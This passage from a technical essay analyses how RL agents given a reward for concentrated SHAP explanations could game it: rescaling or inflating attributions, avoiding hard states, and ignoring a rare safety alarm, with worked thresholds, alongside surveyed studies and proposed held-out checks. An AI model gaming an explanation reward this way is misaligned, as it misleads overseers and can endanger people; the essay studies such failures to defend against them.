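Changing the units is enough to move from one row to another. The base-station agents choose one of eleven allocations, which a programmer could record as 0 to 100 blocks or as options 0 to 10. Recording options instead of blocks divides every SHAP value by ten. The reward then falls from 2.16 to 0.92, almost the minimum, even though the agent and its decision are the same.

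The agent can also change the scale of its SHAP values. These values add up to the difference between the agent's output and its average output over the background data. If an agent doubles the distance of every allocation from that average, it doubles all its SHAP values. It could therefore earn more by overreacting, giving a service too many blocks in busy periods and too few in quiet ones. The task reward discourages this because overreacting causes delay, but the explanation reward would outweigh it if its weight μ were large enough. Q-values that vary more from state to state can raise the reward in the same way, as described in the section on combining rewards.

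In *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues plotted SHAP values for a simulated swimming robot over time. When the robot's action jumped, the SHAP value of its most influential input jumped too. They warn against reading such a jump as a change in the input's importance. The softmax formula has a similar flaw because it scores larger attributions as more concentrated.

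The published SHAP values are large enough for this to matter. *SliceOps* also plots a decision from early in training, with a SHAP value of −1.77 for signal quality. If the other attributions were zero, that decision would earn 1.3 and the later one discussed in the section on experiments would earn about 1,360, even though a single feature would have all the attribution in both. In Rezazadeh and colleagues' first study, the reward would instead fall during training, from 7.2 to 3.9. These figures follow from the formula and don't show that any agent exploited it.

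Adeogun's agents may have the opposite problem. Adeogun doesn't specify which output SHAP explains. If it explains the probability of an action, no attribution can be larger than 1. With 13 features, an agent whose choice depends entirely on one of them would then earn about 0.40, and an agent that relies equally on all 13 would earn 0.39, so the explanation reward would give the agent almost no reason to simplify its decisions.

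Dividing each absolute value by their sum removes the dependence on scale:

pᵢ = |αᵢ| / (|α₁| + … + |αₙ|).

Multiplying every attribution by the same number scales the top and bottom of this fraction equally, so the shares don't change. With these shares, designers need the bounded score 1 − H/ln L from the section on combining rewards, because the inverse can require division by zero. They also need a rule for decisions where every attribution is zero, and perhaps for those where all are tiny. Otherwise, an agent that barely responds to its inputs could get a high score from small errors in its SHAP values.

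This repair doesn't stop an agent from adding the same term to all its Q-values. In the first section's example, adding 10x₁ lowered the entropy from 0.66 to 0.34, even though that calculation already divided by the sum. A better target for SHAP is the difference between the Q-values of the best action and another action. The shared term adds 10 to the attribution of x₁ for both actions, so it cancels in the difference.

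### Avoiding hard cases and ignoring rare dangers

An agent can also earn the reward by steering towards states where decisions are simple (see the section on combining rewards). For example, a delivery robot may take a longer, empty corridor to avoid a crowded one. Its decisions in crowds are still as complicated as before, and an engineer is more likely to ask about those.

Scoring the agent on a fixed set of states removes this incentive, because the agent can't choose those states. But like the published reward, the score doesn't reflect the action the agent has just taken, so fixed states are more useful for testing than for training.

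Ignoring a rare danger is a more serious problem. Suppose an agent should set a machine's speed equal to demand, but stop the machine when a safety alarm sounds. A careful agent uses both inputs, while a careless one uses only demand. When demand is 6 and the alarm is silent, both agents choose a speed of 6. In the background data, demand is always 2.

The careful agent's attributions depend on how often the alarm sounds in the background data. If it sounds in half of the samples, the agent's average speed is 1 when SHAP hides both inputs. Revealing only the demand raises the average to 3, revealing only the silent alarm raises it to 2, and revealing both raises it to 6. Demand therefore contributes 2 or 4, depending on which input is revealed first, and its Shapley value is the average, 3. The alarm contributes 1 or 3, so its Shapley value is 2. The table uses the repaired, bounded score.

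| Share of background data with the alarm sounding | Careful agent (demand, alarm) | Score | Careless agent (demand, alarm) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4, 0 | 1 | 4, 0 | 1 |
| 1 per cent | 3.98, 0.04 | 0.92 | 4, 0 | 1 |
| 50 per cent | 3, 2 | 0.03 | 4, 0 | 1 |

Suppose the alarm sounds once in 10,000 steps, and ignoring it reduces the task reward by 500, an average of 0.05 per step. If the alarm appears in 1 per cent of the background data, the careless agent gains 0.08μ at nearly every step, so ignoring the alarm increases its total reward once μ is above 0.62. If the alarm appears in half the background data, the threshold falls to 0.05. If the alarm never sounds during training, ignoring it doesn't reduce the task reward, so any positive μ is enough.

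Leaving the alarm out of the background data removes the incentive. But in ordinary conditions, an engineer would then see identical SHAP charts for an agent that stops when the alarm sounds and one that doesn't.

### Can SHAP identify the inputs an agent needs?

Engelhardt and colleagues found that trained agents can depend heavily on inputs with low SHAP values. They tested agents on six simulated tasks, one with a lunar lander and five with walking or swimming robots. They measured each input's importance by averaging its absolute SHAP values over 1,000 states. They then hid each input in turn by replacing it with its average, and ran the agent for another 100 episodes each time. If SHAP importance is a good guide, hiding the most important inputs should hurt performance most, so the correlation between importance and performance should be close to −1.

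| Task | Inputs | Correlation between SHAP importance and performance without the input |
|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 8 | −0.91 |
| Lunar lander | 8 | −0.83 |
| Two-legged walker | 17 | −0.69 |
| Four-legged ant | 27 | −0.56 |
| Half-cheetah | 17 | −0.53 |
| One-legged hopper | 11 | −0.04 |

SHAP was a useful guide in most tasks, but not all. The hopper failed almost equally badly whichever input was hidden. Engelhardt and colleagues watched episodes in which hiding a low-importance input had ruined performance, and saw the robots fall over or leave their permitted range. These inputs apparently kept the robots safe, even though they contributed little to the average action. The researchers suspect that SHAP is less informative where a small mistake can cause an irreversible failure, but they have not established the cause.

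They also trained new hoppers that never had a particular input. Most of these reached a return of about 3,000 or more, but none matched the 3,660 of a hopper with every input. This is mildly encouraging for explanation rewards, because an agent that learns from the start to use fewer inputs may lose less return than one that suddenly has an input taken away.

The experiments are also reassuring about background data. To measure the kind of fluctuation that *SliceOps* reported, Engelhardt and colleagues compared SHAP values from small background samples with those from 1,000 points. With random sampling, the error shrank roughly as 1/√N, so quadrupling the number of points, N, about halved it. Choosing the points by clustering, which groups similar states and takes the centre of each group, gave smaller errors. For the swimmer with ten points, their fitted curves imply a typical error of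 about 10 per cent of the action's standard deviation with random sampling and about 2 per cent with clustering.

They conclude that modest amounts of background data are enough, and that clustering takes seconds while the SHAP calculation can take hours. This suggests computing an explanation reward with a small clustered set instead of a new random sample at each step. But the typical error over 1,000 states is a poor guide to the worst one, and the published reward depends on the record with the highest entropy in each batch. The comparison also measures how closely SHAP values match those computed with more data, so it can't detect errors that all the samples share.

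### What do the SHAP values explain?

Beechey and colleagues argued in 2023 that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were "incorrect or incomplete". Researchers had applied the SHAP software to policies and value functions without working out what the results meant. One consequence, described in the first section, is that attributions for a forecast don't explain the agent's choice.

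In tic-tac-toe, an agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its forecast is zero in every state. All nine squares then have an attribution of zero, even when two of the opponent's marks force the agent to block. The decision to block would get the lowest possible explanation reward, although a person could explain it in one sentence.

Explaining the policy avoids this problem but doesn't show how inputs affect performance. Beechey and colleagues describe an agent at a junction where the left and right turns lead to equally short routes. It turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. The sign determines the turn, so it gets a large attribution, but the agent would do equally well if it ignored the sign. An explanation reward could therefore encourage an agent to concentrate on an input that has no effect on its success.

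Another objection is that SHAP can't meaningfully average actions that are merely labels. An average number of blocks is at least meaningful, but each of Adeogun's 18 actions stands for a frequency band and a pair of devices. The average of actions 2 and 18 is action 10, which may stand for a different band and pair. For such agents, Beechey and colleagues explain the probability of each action instead.

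Their most important objection for an explanation reward is that SHAP can combine correlated inputs into impossible states. For example, it could present one of Adeogun's agents with an input that pairs the reward for a fully successful step with readings that show several recent failures.

In their 2025 framework, Beechey and colleagues describe a vehicle that meets two road signs. One points right and gives a distance of 10 miles, and the other points left and gives 2 miles. The vehicle turns the way each sign points. To explain the right turn, SHAP also depends on what the vehicle would do at two signs that don't exist, one pointing right with a distance of 2 miles and one pointing left with a distance of 10.

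If the vehicle would follow the arrow on these signs too, direction gets an attribution of 0.5 and distance gets 0. If it would turn at random, each gets 0.25. The vehicle makes the same turns on every real road in both cases, but only the first explanation is concentrated on one feature. An explanation reward could therefore change how an agent responds to impossible inputs without reducing its task reward. Evidence from outside reinforcement learning indicates that training pressure on an explanation can make it less faithful.

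Beechey and colleagues mainly fill in missing features from states that match the known features, as FastSVERL does. Direction and distance then get 0.25 each, whatever the vehicle would do at an impossible sign, because either one is enough to tell the two junctions apart. This removes the loophole, but it measures the information a feature carries, even if the agent never uses that feature. A vehicle that looks only at the arrow would earn no extra reward for doing so. Designers who reward concentrated attributions have to accept either the loophole or a penalty for correlations that the agent can't control.

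### Do people benefit from explanations with fewer features?

Studies of explainable agents have had mixed results, and none of those described here isolates the effect of the number of features. In the experiment by Das and colleagues described earlier, people learned more about Lunar Lander when the program left out less urgent concepts and grouped repeated moves. By contrast, participants in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) predicted more accurately which tasks a team of agents would do when the explanations showed both certain and uncertain features and how the agents depended on each other. They also rated these explanations higher than a simpler baseline that described each agent separately.

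*CausalXRL* (2026) asked participants to rate two kinds of causal explanation. Models of individual situations averaged 4.63 for helping people understand the agents, and a single graph of the whole task averaged 4.50. The gap was larger for whether the explanation contained enough information, where the averages were 4.38 and 3.75. But people's ratings may be a poor measure of what they understood.

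*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) tested understanding directly. The researchers trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, each with one of four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. A hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and had to identify each agent's goal. Guessing would be correct 25 per cent of the time.

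People were right 53.0 per cent of the time when they saw a video of the agent in a similar situation from its training. The figure was 34.9 per cent with a forecast of the agent's rewards, 28.7 per cent with a description of its next move, and 22.5 per cent with a map highlighting the parts of the screen that most influenced that move. For all four goals, the most common answer from people who saw the map was wrong.

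Of the four, these maps are the closest to a list of SHAP values, and they suggest why concentrating attribution on one feature may not help. A map can highlight a ghost whether the agent is running away from it or hunting it. Similarly, an engineer can't tell from a SHAP chart with nearly all the attribution on traffic whether the agent is protecting urgent messages or neglecting them. The result doesn't carry over directly, because a map of a video game differs from a chart with three labelled bars. Neither was designed to reveal a long-term goal.

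Towers and colleagues also asked people how easy they found each explanation and how well they understood it. Neither rating correlated with accuracy, and people were often overconfident. When people saw the descriptions of the next move, their more confident answers were less likely to be right. An explanation that looks simple could make people more overconfident if they take its simplicity as a sign that they understand the agent.

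Experts can misread attributions too. In their 2023 paper, Beechey and colleagues gave a plausible explanation of why a simulated taxi's position on one axis contributed more than its position on the other. In 2025, they reported that they had accidentally swapped the two values. They say their discussion considered only some of the ways the features interact, but was not entirely wrong.

If people prefer short explanations, designers can provide them without changing the agent. A chart for one of Adeogun's agents could show the three largest attributions and combine the other ten into a single bar. An explanation reward could make such a short list nearly complete, because the other inputs would have little influence. Whether this is worth a loss in performance depends on how much better people understand a complete short list than a shortened long one. The radio and trading studies didn't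 test this.

### Checks that play no part in training

Designers can test for these problems with measures the agent was not rewarded for. One is the entropy of the attributions after dividing them by their sum. They can compute it on the same fixed states for agents trained with and without the explanation reward. If softmax entropy falls from 0.46 to 0.06 while this measure stays at 0.60, the attributions have grown larger without becoming more concentrated.

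Such tests should include states that the finished agent visited recently. Beechey and Şimşek use networks to predict an agent's behaviour from incomplete states, and these networks were less accurate when trained on the agent's old training data than on new data. Correcting for the difference between the old and new policies reduced this loss of accuracy but didn't eliminate it.

A second explainer makes it harder for an agent to succeed by exploiting one explainer's weaknesses. For an agent trained with SHAP, the second explainer could be the method from Beechey and colleagues that fills in missing features from matching states. Their framework can also attribute the agent's return. It hides features in one state, lets the agent act on the remaining features in that state, and measures how much the return changes. In the tic-tac-toe example, this gives the highest attributions to the two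 marks that force the block.

The two explainers will sometimes give different attributions even for an agent that isn't gaming the reward, as they do for the vehicle that follows arrows. Designers should therefore compare the size of the difference with that for an agent trained without the explanation reward. If the reward makes SHAP's attributions much more concentrated but leaves the other explainer's unchanged, the agent has probably not become simpler. Two explainers can also share a weakness, so similar attributions don't prove that the agent has become simpler.

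Deletion tests, which hide inputs and measure the effect, don't rely on Shapley values. The experiments by Engelhardt and colleagues suggest three precautions. Designers should hide inputs in groups as well as one at a time, because removing several inputs that mattered little individually often made performance collapse. They should look at individual episodes, because an average can conceal large differences; a swimmer that couldn't see the angle of its front end either did very well or came to a standstill. They should also track failures, because a fall matters more than a small loss of speed.

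A deletion test can still miss the safety alarm. If the alarm sounds once in 10,000 steps, a test of 20,000 steps contains two alarms on average, and about 14 per cent of such tests contain none. In an ordinary step, replacing the alarm's value with its average changes almost nothing, because the average is close to "silent". A better test is to switch the alarm on deliberately in many different states and check that the machine stops. Designers must know in advance which rare inputs matter, as they usually do for safety equipment.

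Tests with people should ask questions that have right answers. Towers and colleagues' method would suit the base station. Researchers could train one agent to minimise delay and another to minimise dropped traffic, then ask network engineers to tell them apart from their explanations. The questions need care because people can sometimes answer correctly without understanding the agent. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, the forecast of rewards helped mainly with the agent that tried to lose a life, which was the only one with negative rewards. The prediction test suggested in the section on experiments should include rare situations, because people could predict an agent well in ordinary ones without knowing that it ignores alarms.

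Each of these checks loses some of its value when designers use it to choose the weight μ or to pick the best of many agents, because selection favours agents that happen to suit the test. Designers should reserve at least one check, preferably the one with people, for the agent they intend to deploy.
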